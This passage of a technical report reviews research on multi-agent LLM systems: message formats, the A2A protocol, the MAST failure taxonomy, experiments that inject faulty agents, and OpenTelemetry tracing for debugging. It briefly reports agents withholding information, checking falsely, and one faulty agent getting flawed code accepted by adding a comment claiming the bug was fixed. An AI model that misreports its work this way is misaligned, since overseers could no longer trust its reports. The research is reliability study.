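In TalkHier's two-level hierarchy, a main supervisor directs an agent that drafts an answer, an evaluation team, and an agent that revises the draft. The evaluation team has its own supervisor, which gives each evaluator a criterion and summarises their feedback. The main supervisor then accepts the draft or sends it for revision. The threshold for acceptance is a phrase such as "ensuring correctness", so a program could not check whether the supervisor applied it properly.

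TalkHier correctly answered an average of 88.4% of questions across five subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The best rival multi-agent systems, AgentVerse and AgentPrune, scored 83.7% and 83.6%. GPT-4o, the model behind all of these systems, scored 70.1% with a single answer and 71.2% with a majority vote over seven answers. ReAct, a single agent that alternates between reasoning and actions, scored 58.5%, or 67.2% with seven votes. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 87.6%.

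TalkHier also came first on WikiQA, a set of questions with free-text answers, by two measures of similarity to reference answers. On a third task, writing Japanese advertising headlines, it scored 8.6 for faithfulness to the product, compared with 6.3 for OKG, a system built for advertising. It scored 6.2 for attractiveness, below GPT-4o alone (6.5) and ReAct (7.0), although Wang and colleagues mention attractiveness as a strength.

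These comparisons mix the message format with everything else in the system, including its appetite for tokens. TalkHier processed 40,000 to 48,000 tokens per exam question, at a cost of about 15 cents. For the present question the more useful results come from versions of TalkHier with one feature changed, which the researchers tested on three of the five subjects:

| Version | Average score (%) | Change (points) |
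|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87.21 | |
| Plain-text messages | 84.43 | −2.78 |
| No intermediate outputs in messages | 82.55 | −4.66 |
| No background in messages | 78.30 | −8.91 |
| Neither background nor intermediate outputs | 82.25 | −4.96 |
| No evaluation supervisor | 81.86 | −5.35 |
| No evaluation team | 76.15 | −11.06 |
| ReAct, a single agent | 67.33 | −19.88 |

Changing the message format lowered the score by 2.8 points, while removing the evaluation team lowered it by 11. Removing only the team's supervisor, which eliminates one layer of the hierarchy but keeps the evaluators, lowered it by 5.4. On these figures, checking the answer mattered most, followed by the extra layer and then the message format.

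The effect of the format is also less certain than the table suggests. One of the three subjects, moral scenarios, has 895 questions, while physics and machine learning have about 100 and 110. Calculated from the percentages, the structured version's lead is about 8 questions in moral scenarios, 5 in physics and 2 or 3 in machine learning, or roughly 15 out of 1,100 in total. Because the average gives each subject equal weight, the five physics questions account for more than half of the 2.8-point gap. If every question counted equally, the gap would be about 1.4 points.

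The content of the messages seems to have mattered more than their layout. Every version that dropped a field scored below the plain-text version, in which agents could presumably still pass on the same information in their own words. Oddly, dropping the background alone lowered the score more than dropping both the background and the intermediate outputs. Intermediate outputs may confuse an agent that doesn't know the background, or the difference of a few points may just be noise.

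### Tasks, messages and artifacts in A2A

Only TalkHier's own agents use its message format. Agents from different companies need a common format to delegate work to each other. Google published the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol for this purpose in April 2025. According to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the text of version 1.0 became final in March 2026, and in August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also manages other standards for agents.

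The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines these objects:

- A *task* is a unit of work with a unique ID.
- A *message* is one turn of communication. It has a role, "user" or "agent", and one or more parts.
- A *part* contains text, a file or structured data.
- An *artifact* is something the agent produced for the task, such as a document, and also consists of parts.

Each task has a *status*, which gives its current state and can include a message and a timestamp. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* reference page lists a task's ID and status as required. A task can also contain its artifacts, a history of its messages, and a context ID that links it to related tasks.

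A task starts in the "submitted" state and then moves to "working". It may pause if the agent needs more input or a login, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. (A ninth state, "unspecified", exists for technical reasons.) Programs can enforce this order because the protocol defines an error for each illegal move. For example, an orchestrator that sends another message to a completed task gets an "unsupported operation" error and has to open a new task. Ghumare notes that version 1.0 is stricter about the order than its predecessor, because a server now raises an error if an agent sends a status update before creating the task.

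In the margin case, the orchestrator would send a message asking for revenue, and worker A would return a task and later an artifact. A reader could see when the task started, whether it paused, when it finished and which artifact belongs to it. If the orchestrator asked for a correction, the new request would get its own ID, and the shared context ID would link it to the original request.

A2A standardises the outer structure of what agents send but leaves most of the content to developers. Worker A could put the text "4,200" in its artifact and mark the task as completed without breaking any rule of the protocol. To catch the missing unit, developers would have to send the earlier record as structured data and check it against their own schema.

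The protocol also deliberately limits what an observer can learn. One of its guiding principles is "opaque execution", which lets agents work together without revealing their reasoning, plans or tools. Companies that offer agents to customers have good reasons to want this. But for someone debugging the margin case, the words "in thousands" may be in another company's log. Even the message history may be incomplete, because a server may return fewer messages than the client asked for. Claude Code, by contrast, saves the worker's full transcript, which can be read later.

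### Do rigid formats harm reasoning?

Easier checking may not justify a fixed format if the format makes a worker's answers worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that this can happen. It compared prose answers with several kinds of formatted answer, using five models of the time. Reasoning generally got worse under format restrictions, and stricter restrictions tended to do more harm. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in prose, 75% when the prompt simply asked for JSON, and 49% when the prompt also specified the fields.

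Part of the harm came from the order of the fields. On a task that asks for the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo's "JSON mode" always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model answered before reasoning. Some of the other losses probably had little to do with reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87% to 23% on GSM8K when the fields were specified, but software could not parse 60% of its JSON answers. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a list, JSON mode did about as well as prose or better. Tam and colleagues suggest that a restricted set of answers leaves less room for error.

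Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that makes software for constrained decoding. Kurt's main criticism, which was fair, was that the formatted and unformatted tests had used different prompts. One of the JSON prompts told the model "You must use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and the structured answers scored slightly higher: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects. The company stands to benefit from this result, and tests on one small model can't settle the matter. Kurt's schema for the last-letter task also allowed only four-letter answers, which rules out some mistakes regardless of format.

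Two larger studies from 2026 help to explain the disagreement. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing, and separated the effect of asking for a format from that of enforcing it. On six open models, asking alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points compared with free prose. Enforcing the format through constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6 points, but raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92%. A developer who looked only at the share of valid outputs would have missed the loss of accuracy.

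The remedy was to have the model reason and answer in prose first, then rewrite the answer in the required format. This improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it significantly in only 2, but it roughly doubles the number of tokens.

Newer commercial models mostly didn't have the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did as well or slightly better on average when the prompt asked for a format. In one exception, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 59 points when software forced it to answer in XML, another format with named fields. It filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem. It had no such trouble with JSON. Lee and colleagues think its training probably covered JSON and did not carry over to XML.

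Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement by itself does no harm if the comparison is fair. Their proof keeps the prompt *x* and the model's reasoning *R* the same. Let *Y\** be the correct answer, and let *Z*ₜ be the probability that the model gives to allowed tokens at step *t* on the way to that answer. Blocking the other tokens changes the probability of the correct answer to:

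P_constrained(Y\* | x, R) = P(Y\* | x, R) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

No *Z* can be greater than 1, so if the schema allows the correct answer, its probability rises or stays the same. Suppose worker A would write the correct unit, "thousand", with a probability of 60%, "million" with 10%, and "k", which is not on the list, with 30%. If software blocks "k", the probability of "thousand" rises to 60/70, or 86%. But the probability of "million" also rises, from 10% to 14%, and the record looks equally valid with either unit.

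The proof covers only the final answer. Lee and colleagues often made models write their reasoning inside the required format too, which may explain the small loss they found from enforcement. Nguyen and colleagues tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that constrained decoding did better than unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format were the same. Most of the gain came from rules about valid answers, such as "exactly eight letters", rather than from enforcing the format itself. For worker A, this favours a specific list of units over a field that accepts any text.

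Reading a figure from a filing also takes less reasoning than solving a competition problem, and Lee and colleagues expect a smaller loss on such simple extraction. Neither study tested complicated schemas with many nested fields. For the margin system, the safest design would let worker A read the filing and take notes freely, then fill in the record. The notes could go into the log alongside the record.

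### Does structure make a run easier to inspect?

The studies so far measure whether the system got the right answer, how much it cost and whether software could parse the output. None measures whether a person could find a fault faster. Wang and colleagues say that intermediate outputs support traceability, but they report only task scores. Hong and colleagues come closer by counting how often people had to correct the finished code, but this shows how many faults remained, not how hard they were to find.

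No published experiment seems to have given developers the same failed runs with prose messages and with structured ones, then compared how often and how quickly they found the cause. Both versions would need to contain the same information. Otherwise, the experiment would mostly measure the benefit of extra information, such as a unit of measurement, rather than the benefit of structure.

The closest research studies the log as a whole. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) finds that some failures cannot be traced reliably when the log records what agents wrote but not what they received. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) presents a tool that converts a long, messy trace into a structured summary and then locates failures better than earlier methods. This is some evidence that structure helps with diagnosis, but the tool adds the structure after the run, so the agents' own messages could have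 been in any style. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that records of deployed systems often omit handoffs between agents or represent them poorly, so even a well-designed message may never reach the person who needs it.

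## How do these systems fail, and does an orchestrator stop errors from spreading?

In the margin case, worker A leaves out a unit, the analyst doesn't ask for it and the verifier approves the result. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorts the failures into 14 modes, listed as the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

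### The 14 failure modes in MAST

The frameworks were ChatDev, MetaGPT, Magentic-One, HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2 and OpenManus. Their agents wrote programs, solved mathematics problems and did general tasks such as those in GAIA. They used models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 families and the open models Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama.

Six experts first examined 150 traces without fixed categories, noting what went wrong and then grouping their notes. Annotators who then labelled traces independently reached an agreement of κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An LLM labelled the larger collection, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

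The table gives each mode's share of all failures in 1,642 traces. The last column follows from the definitions of the modes and is not part of MAST.

| Failure mode | Share (%) | Possible with one agent? |
|---|---|---|
| *System design issues* | *44.2* | |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8 | Yes |
| Disobeying the role specification | 1.5 | No, if it means acting as another agent |
| Repeating steps | 15.7 | Yes |
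| Losing the conversation history | 2.8 | Yes |
| Not recognising when to stop | 12.4 | Yes |
| *Misalignment between agents* | *32.3* | |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.2 | Yes |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8 | Yes, from the user |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4 | Yes |
| Withholding information | 0.85 | No |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9 | No |
| Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2 | Yes |
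| *Task verification* | *23.5* | |
| Stopping too early | 6.2 | Yes |
| Checking nothing or too little | 8.2 | Yes |
| Checking incorrectly | 9.1 | Yes |

One run can contain several failures. The margin run would probably get three labels: withholding information, failing to ask for clarification and checking incorrectly.

Only three of the modes need more than one agent, and they make up about 4% of the failures. A single agent might still avoid a much larger share of the failures. For example, an agent that had read the filing itself would not need to ask anyone about the unit. To measure how many failures come from dividing the work, researchers would have to label single-agent runs on the same tasks.

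Failures that require two agents can look ordinary. In one AppWorld run, a supervisor repeatedly tried to log in with the wrong kind of username. The worker handling the phone application had information about the correct format but didn't pass it on, and the supervisor didn't ask.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give a different impression in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide for organisations. They list six failure modes and associate only one, errors cascading from step to step, with a single agent. But they chose modes that matter when agents interact, whereas Cemri and colleagues started from whatever went wrong in the traces.

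MAST's first two groups account for 76.5% of failures in its full collection of traces and 79% in a subset of 210. People often cite the 79% as if it described the full collection and showed what caused the failures. For example, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) write in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that 79% of the failures come from specification and coordination rather than from the limits of the model. The names of the groups don't establish a cause, because MAST counts repeated steps as a design issue even though a stronger model might repeat fewer steps in the same design.

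Cemri and colleagues measured failure rates of 41% to 87% for these systems on benchmarks, although Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write that the systems fail at these rates "in production". The rates don't show how often deployed products fail. They also don't show which design is better, because different frameworks were tested on different benchmarks.

### What the repairs achieved

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the frameworks. In ChatDev, they first rewrote the roles so that only the senior agent in a discussion could end it. They then changed the workflow so that the agents kept revising the code until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that they had addressed every review, or they reached a limit on rounds.

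On a set of small programming projects, ChatDev's success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4% with the new roles and to 40.6% with the new workflow. These percentages are consistent with a test of 32 projects, which would mean that the new roles produced three more working programs than the original ChatDev and the new workflow five more. On HumanEval, where each problem requires writing a single function, the rate rose only from 89.6% to 91.5%.

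AG2 was tested on school mathematics problems with two separate changes: a more detailed prompt, and a new team of a solver, a coder and a verifier. With GPT-4, the prompt raised accuracy from 84.8% to 89.8%, while the new team reached 85.5%, a gain within the variation between runs. With GPT-4o, each change raised accuracy from 84.3% to about 89%.

The ChatDev result gives some support to hierarchy, because both repairs gave senior agents more control over when work ends. But the repaired system still failed on about six in ten projects. Weak checks may be one reason. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program that passed ChatDev's review because the code compiled, although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess.

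Failure modes also appeared in runs that ended successfully, so a failure label means that something went wrong, but not necessarily that it caused the final failure. Identifying the agent and step responsible is a separate and harder problem.

### Communication failures in debates

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked more closely at what happens after agents see each other's answers. Their agents debated questions from eight datasets covering finance, medicine, ethics, programming and other subjects. Of the 7,300 tasks they ran, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. They built a taxonomy from the 3,211 of these debates that lasted more than one round.

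The taxonomy has six broad categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools or evidence. A debate can fall into several. Recovery failures, in which agents don't correct a mistake despite having the chance, appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. Consensus failures, such as agreeing before anyone has checked the evidence, appeared in 83.4%.

Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% still contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Recovery failures differed much more, appearing in 37% of successful debates and 94% of comparable failed ones. Part of this gap may exist because the LLM that labelled the failed debates had been told that they failed. When the initial majority was wrong, the group reached the right answer only about a third of the time.

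In some runs a supervisor reviewed the answers, asked follow-up questions and made the final decision if necessary. This made the group less likely to switch back and forth between answers, but it did not reduce the overall failure rate. Giving agents access to evidence through retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several documents.

Pitre and colleagues also tried to predict three kinds of error one round before they began. Their program used only the pattern of answers and stated confidence, such as how many agents had changed their minds. It was tested on 304 debates:

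| Error to predict | Errors caught in advance (%) | Warnings that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 69 | 60 |
| Failure to settle a disagreement | 70 | 52 |
| Failure to recover after an agent has no answer | 74 | 88 |

The program misses more than a quarter of the errors, although the paper's introduction describes the share it catches as "very high". It also doesn't predict whether a debate will end in a wrong answer. The three errors were about as common in debates that ended correctly as in those that did not, so many correct warnings would be about debates that were going to end correctly anyway.

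These results apply only partly to hierarchies. All the agents in a debate work on the same question, while workers in a hierarchy usually have different subtasks. Pitre and colleagues note that their debates do not cover tool-heavy tasks or long projects in which agents coordinate through files. Their agents also used open models, several of them small or old, such as Mistral-7B.

### The orchestrator as checkpoint and as single point of failure

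An orchestrator receives every report before combining them, so it can stop an error from spreading. In the margin case, it could check the tiny result by sending worker A back to the filing. But the orchestrator also writes every assignment. If it wrongly treats the question as one about net profit, both workers and the analyst may complete their assignments correctly and still produce the wrong answer.

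*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same two effects. An orchestrator can keep one worker's error from spreading if it checks the workers' reports against independent evidence, but it spreads a false premise if it sends that premise to every worker. It can also introduce an error when it summarizes the reports, by leaving out a worker's correct finding.

Reid and colleagues add that an orchestrator's mistakes in dividing the work or choosing a worker affect everything that follows, because the workers generally can't see the full task.

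Agreement among workers is a weak check on the orchestrator. Suppose two workers look up the same figure and each gets the unit wrong in 10% of runs, independently of the other. They disagree in 18% of runs, which alerts the orchestrator, and both get it wrong in only 1%. Now suppose the orchestrator itself gets the unit wrong in 10% of runs and puts the wrong unit in both assignments. If the workers accept it, their reports agree on the wrong unit in at least 10% of runs.

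Workers that share a model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so the 1% figure is optimistic. Reid and colleagues call this risk "monoculture collapse".

An experiment in *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) fits this reasoning. Using questions from HotpotQA, it compared errors in the task input that all agents share with errors in one agent's input. Accuracy was lower with the shared error in every combination of model and workflow. The error was in the task and not in an orchestrator's instructions, but a worker that has only its assignment would presumably be just as exposed to an error in those instructions.

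### Experiments with faulty agents

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent unreliable and measured how much the system's performance dropped. They compared two linear systems, in which each agent passes its work to the next; two flat systems, in which agents talk as equals; and two hierarchical systems. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging which of two texts is better.

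They introduced faults in two ways. In the first, an LLM rewrote an agent's instructions so that it kept doing its job but made mistakes that were hard to spot. In the second, software intercepted the agent's messages and an LLM put errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences. The other agents had no warning. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Model and fault | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
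|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no fault | 55.6 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| GPT-3.5, rewritten instructions | 38.2 | 43.9 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5, altered messages | 38.3 | 40.3 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o, no fault | 67.2 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o, rewritten instructions | 30.1 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o, altered messages | 44.1 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
| Average drop | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

The two hierarchical systems lost least in every case. One was a debate in which a judge chose between two debaters, one of them faulty. The other was AgentVerse, in which a group works on one problem and a critic gives the final output. There, the faulty agent was the problem solver. Neither was a typical system in which an orchestrator gives workers separate subtasks.

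Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to a higher-level agent that always sees several answers to the same subtask. The margin system lacks this protection because only worker A looks up revenue. To add it, a developer would need to have a second worker look up the same figure.

Extra checking also helped without a hierarchy. In Self-collaboration, a linear system for programming, a faulty coder agent lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3. When Huang and colleagues told every agent to challenge doubtful work and added an inspector that corrected messages, the score rose to 75.0.

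Some of the checks were easy to fool. In one programming task, the other agents found an error in the code but accepted the same code after the faulty agent added a comment saying it had corrected the bug. An orchestrator that relies on a worker's description of its work has the same weakness.

#### Faults higher up

The main experiment put the fault in a worker agent, so it tested the orchestrator only as a check on other agents' errors. Huang and colleagues also ran smaller experiments with the fault in an agent that directs others. MetaGPT's programming score fell from 50.0 to 26.8 with a faulty engineer and to 22.0 with a faulty product manager. In Camel, a flat system of two agents, the score fell from 62.2 to 29.3 with a faulty assistant and to 25.3 when the fault was in the agent giving instructions.

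They also made two agents in AgentVerse faulty at once and gave the system 50 mathematics questions. When the faults came from rewritten instructions, the system answered 8 correctly with only the solver faulty, 7 with the solver and critic faulty, and 1 with the solver and planner faulty. When the faults came from altered messages, the choice of second agent mattered less, and the system answered 7 correctly with the critic faulty and 6 with the planner faulty.

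All these results suggest that faults higher up do more damage, though some of the gaps are small. None of the experiments made only the orchestrator faulty in a system of one orchestrator and several workers. The closest design was a leader with three workers. It lost 6 to 8 points on the mathematics questions when an agent was faulty, compared with 8 to 12 for four agents that all talked to each other, a difference of one or two questions out of 50.

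The models are old by late-2026 standards. Huang and colleagues repeated parts of the study with Llama 3.1 70B and o1-mini, both also from 2024, and the hierarchical systems again lost the least. With rewritten instructions, for example, the Llama version lost 9 points in the hierarchical arrangement, 38 in the flat one and 62 in the linear one.

### Later tests

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) tested faults in the messages themselves by losing or corrupting them at several points in a run. Its results were less favourable to hierarchy. At two of these points, hierarchical, sequential and flat systems did about equally well. At a third, the success rate of the hierarchical and sequential systems fell to 0%, while the flat system still succeeded about 67% of the time when the message was lost and 42% when it was corrupted.

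The two studies are compatible because a judge with two answers can do without one, whereas a fault on a result's only route to the user makes the run fail. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, switching to a flat arrangement rescued 19% to 27% of the failed runs, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5%. A stronger model can't use a message that never arrives, but software could detect the loss and resend the message, which is easier than detecting a plausible but incorrect figure.

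*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs, including some from Magentic-One. An error typically passed through five recorded steps, such as handoffs, before it became visible. In 90% of the Magentic-One runs, the agents did not use recorded evidence that contradicted the error. Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a progress ledger, which it uses to check whether the team is repeating itself. This helped the system detect trouble in 41% of runs, more often than the other systems did, but it did not then respond effectively.

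This is direct evidence from a true orchestrator that noticing a loop is not enough to fix its cause. We can't use it to estimate how often the ledger works, because the study included only failed runs and so left out any that the ledger helped to succeed. Kim and colleagues instead compared whole systems, and found that errors grew less in centralized systems than in independent ones.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that developers test for faults instead of inferring resilience from a diagram. They can delay one worker, corrupt another's input, and check whether the orchestrator distinguishes missing, late and conflicting evidence. In the margin system, a developer could delete the unit from worker A's report and count how often the orchestrator requests it. The developer should also test a wrong unit in the assignments, since a system that catches a missing unit may not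 catch a wrong one.

### Do the older counts still apply?

MAST's percentages probably don't describe the systems of late 2026, because they depend on the mix of frameworks, tasks and models, and all three have changed. Some older failures came from models that could not follow a format. In *MASLab* (2025), format errors made up 53% of AgentVerse's failures on one set of exam questions and 57% on a set of mathematics problems when it ran on Qwen2.5 14B. Newer commercial models rarely fail to follow common formats.

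Other failures have persisted. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to agents using three newer models. Of these labels, incorrect verification most clearly separated failed runs from successful ones. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also matched failures they saw with Claude Opus 4.6 to MAST's failure modes.

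New studies can also base their failure counts partly on older agents. *MASIF*, a benchmark published in October 2026, took 1,048 of its 1,828 traces from MAST's collection and added 780 from newer systems for web navigation and research.

MAST also provides little information about agents that belong to different companies. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), MAST's traces came from systems with a shared orchestrator and workspace. When each agent keeps its own private records, new failures appear, such as an agent never discovering that another has the necessary skill. Other failures get worse, such as an orchestrator not asking for clarification.

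The list of failure modes has therefore remained more useful than the percentages. Developers can still use it to label failed runs, but they need to count failures in their own system to decide which to fix first. No published study seems to have counted them for a hierarchy running on the leading models of late 2026.

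## What must be recorded for a run to be debugged?

Developers need records of their system's runs to count its failures. To fix a failure, they have to trace the wrong answer back to the step that produced it. In a hierarchy, that step may be in a worker's history, which the orchestrator never received.

### Traces, spans and parent links

Software usually builds a trace from entries called spans. At the start of a run, it creates a unique identifier and attaches it to everything that follows. It then writes one span for each model call, tool call and assignment to an agent, recording the span's own ID, its start and end times, and the ID of its parent, the span that started it. A worker's tool calls therefore appear under the assignment that started the worker.

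Each step's record needs a parent link as well as a time and an agent name. A list sorted by time mixes together the steps of two parallel workers. Recording agent names helps, but if the orchestrator sends worker A back to the filing, both visits have the same name, and the parent link is needed to distinguish them.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains common names for these fields so that different companies' tools can read the same traces. In its conventions for generative AI, `chat` is a model call, `execute_tool` is a tool call and `invoke_agent` is an assignment to an agent. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, recommends that the calling agent write the `invoke_agent` span and the called agent record its own steps under its own name. That way the handoff should appear in the trace even if the called agent never starts.

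### The margin case as a trace

The table shows the failed run from the margin case. It omits worker B's individual steps, the model calls inside spans 2, 8 and 9, and the orchestrator's earlier model calls.

| Span | Parent | Seconds | Operation | Agent | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0–34 | `invoke_agent` | Orchestrator | Receives the question; answers that the margin fell |
| 2 | 1 | 1–5 | `invoke_agent` | Strategist | Plan: find revenue, find operating income, divide, check |
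| 3 | 1 | 6–16 | `invoke_agent` | Worker A | Assignment: find revenue. Report: "4,200" |
| 4 | 3 | 6–8 | `chat` | Worker A | Asks for the filing |
| 5 | 3 | 8–11 | `execute_tool` | Worker A | The income statement, headed "in thousands" |
| 6 | 3 | 11–16 | `chat` | Worker A | Input: assignment and filing. Output: "4,200" |
| 7 | 1 | 6–18 | `invoke_agent` | Worker B | Assignment: find operating income. Report: "0.63" |
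| 8 | 1 | 19–23 | `invoke_agent` | Analyst | Input: "4,200" and "0.63". Output: 0.015% |
| 9 | 1 | 24–28 | `invoke_agent` | Verifier | Input: 0.015%. Output: approved |
| 10 | 1 | 29–34 | `chat` | Orchestrator | Input: all the reports. Output: the margin fell |

A developer would start at the wrong answer, 0.015%, and work backwards. That figure comes from span 8, where the arithmetic is correct. A search for "4,200" leads to span 6, where "in thousands" appears in the input but is missing from the output.

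The developer has to search because the parent links don't connect these two spans directly. The analyst and worker A both have the orchestrator as their parent. The links record which agent started which, but not where a figure came from. If the analyst's input had a field with the ID of the source span, the developer wouldn't have to search.

How much a developer can find out depends on which parts of the trace the software keeps:

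| What the software keeps | Does "4,200" lack a unit? | Did the filing give the unit? | Did the verifier open the filing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's final report | Visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| Everything the models wrote, but nothing they received | Visible | Not visible | Visible |
| All spans, but no text | Not visible | Not visible | Visible |
| All spans, with inputs and outputs | Visible | Visible | Visible |

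The final reports alone don't show whether worker A ignored the heading, the tool returned the table without it, or the software cut it off to save space. Each problem needs a different fix. A record of everything the models wrote doesn't show which one occurred either, because the filing was an input to worker A. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* found the same kind of problem in real traces that lacked inputs.

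### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry recommends the third row of that table, spans without text, as the default. For a model call, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* always require the type of operation and the provider. Other fields cover the model requested, the model that answered, the randomness settings, the number of tokens and the reason the model stopped. For a tool call, they include the tool's name and ID. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add the agent's name, ID and version, which can help a developer tell whether someone changed an agent between two runs.

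In OpenTelemetry, developers have to switch on the recording of instructions, inputs, outputs, tool arguments and tool results. It is off by default because these are often large and may contain personal data, and because the people who monitor a system may have no right to read its users' messages. OpenTelemetry considers recording the text inside spans suitable mainly for testing before release. For busy or sensitive production systems, it recommends storing the text elsewhere, with separate access controls, and putting only a reference in the span.

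Separate storage also helps with rare failures. Operators often keep only a fraction of their traces to save money. If they keep a random tenth, the trace of a failure that happens once has a 90% chance of being lost. Under the conventions, software that uploads text to separate storage should do so even if it discards the span.

A trace can mislead even with recording switched on, because the conventions allow software to shorten long messages. If the software cut the heading from the copy of the filing in span 5, a developer would wrongly conclude that worker A never had the unit.

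A missing span is also ambiguous. In the margin trace, the lack of a tool call under the verifier may mean that it never opened the filing or that the call was not recorded. Application code often runs tools directly, and OpenTelemetry asks developers to add spans by hand for any tool that automatic recording does not cover. The missing span proves that the verifier never opened the filing only if every tool it could have used writes a span.

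The error fields wouldn't help here either. They record problems such as timeouts and invalid certificates, and every step of the margin run finished normally.

OpenTelemetry's conventions are still changing. A later version adds an operation for a whole workflow and describes calls to agents in the same program separately. *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation* (Krishnachaitanyakc, 2026) proposed a separate `plan` operation because planning has its own duration, errors and child steps. Without one, a strategist's work looks like any other agent's. The project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026. They had no official release there as of 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026).

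Companies have adopted them anyway. In October, Anthropic announced in *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) that it would offer traces in this format for agents it hosts and for developers' own programs. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that the feature was in public beta.

Connecting each agent framework to the conventions takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work, with a program that checks the resulting spans and engineers who review the code.

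### Why an identical rerun may differ

A developer who suspects worker A will want to run the question again. The second run may go differently for several reasons.

A model gives each possible next token a probability, and software usually picks one partly at random. Developers can reduce the randomness or supply a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. The provider may also have updated the model behind a general name, which is a good reason to record the exact version that answered.

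Web pages and other sources may have changed since the first run. In a hierarchy, the workers' timing can also vary. If two workers finish in a different order in the next run, the orchestrator may read their reports in a different order. Its context then differs even if the reports are identical.

If worker A leaves out the unit in one run out of five, a developer who reruns the question five times has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of never seeing the failure. If a repair did nothing, the developer would have the same chance of seeing five clean runs after it, and would need 14 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

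### Checkpoints and replay

Developers can avoid most of this repetition with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the system's state at one moment. It includes each agent's context, the plan and any files the agents have changed. In a replay, software restores the checkpoint and returns the stored tool results instead of calling the tools again.

In the margin case, a developer could restore the state just before span 6 and run that model call 20 times with the same filing. If the unit is missing from about four of the outputs, the fault is in that step. The developer can then add "give the currency and scale" to worker A's instructions and run the call 20 more times. If the change made no difference, the chance of the unit appearing in all 20 outputs would be about 1%. The test takes 40 model calls, whereas 40 full runs would take several hundred.

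Software can also replay the stored model outputs. This reproduces the original run exactly, but it cannot test a repair, because a changed instruction needs a new answer from the model. After that answer, the run may differ from the recording. If worker A now opens a different page, the recording has no result for it, so the software has to call the real tool or stop. Restoring a checkpoint also does not undo actions outside the system, such as an email an agent has already sent.

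Epperson, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, built AGDebugger, a tool for debugging conversations between agents. A developer can reset the conversation to an earlier message, steer the agents from there, and keep track of the branches in a diagram. Epperson and colleagues note that OpenAI's Playground already let developers edit earlier messages, but only in a chat with a single model.

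### Anthropic's separate session log

A checkpoint helps a developer investigate a crash only if it survives that crash. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, from April 2026, describes a hosted service that at first kept each agent's log, control program and code execution environment together in one container, an isolated package of software. If the container failed, the log was lost.

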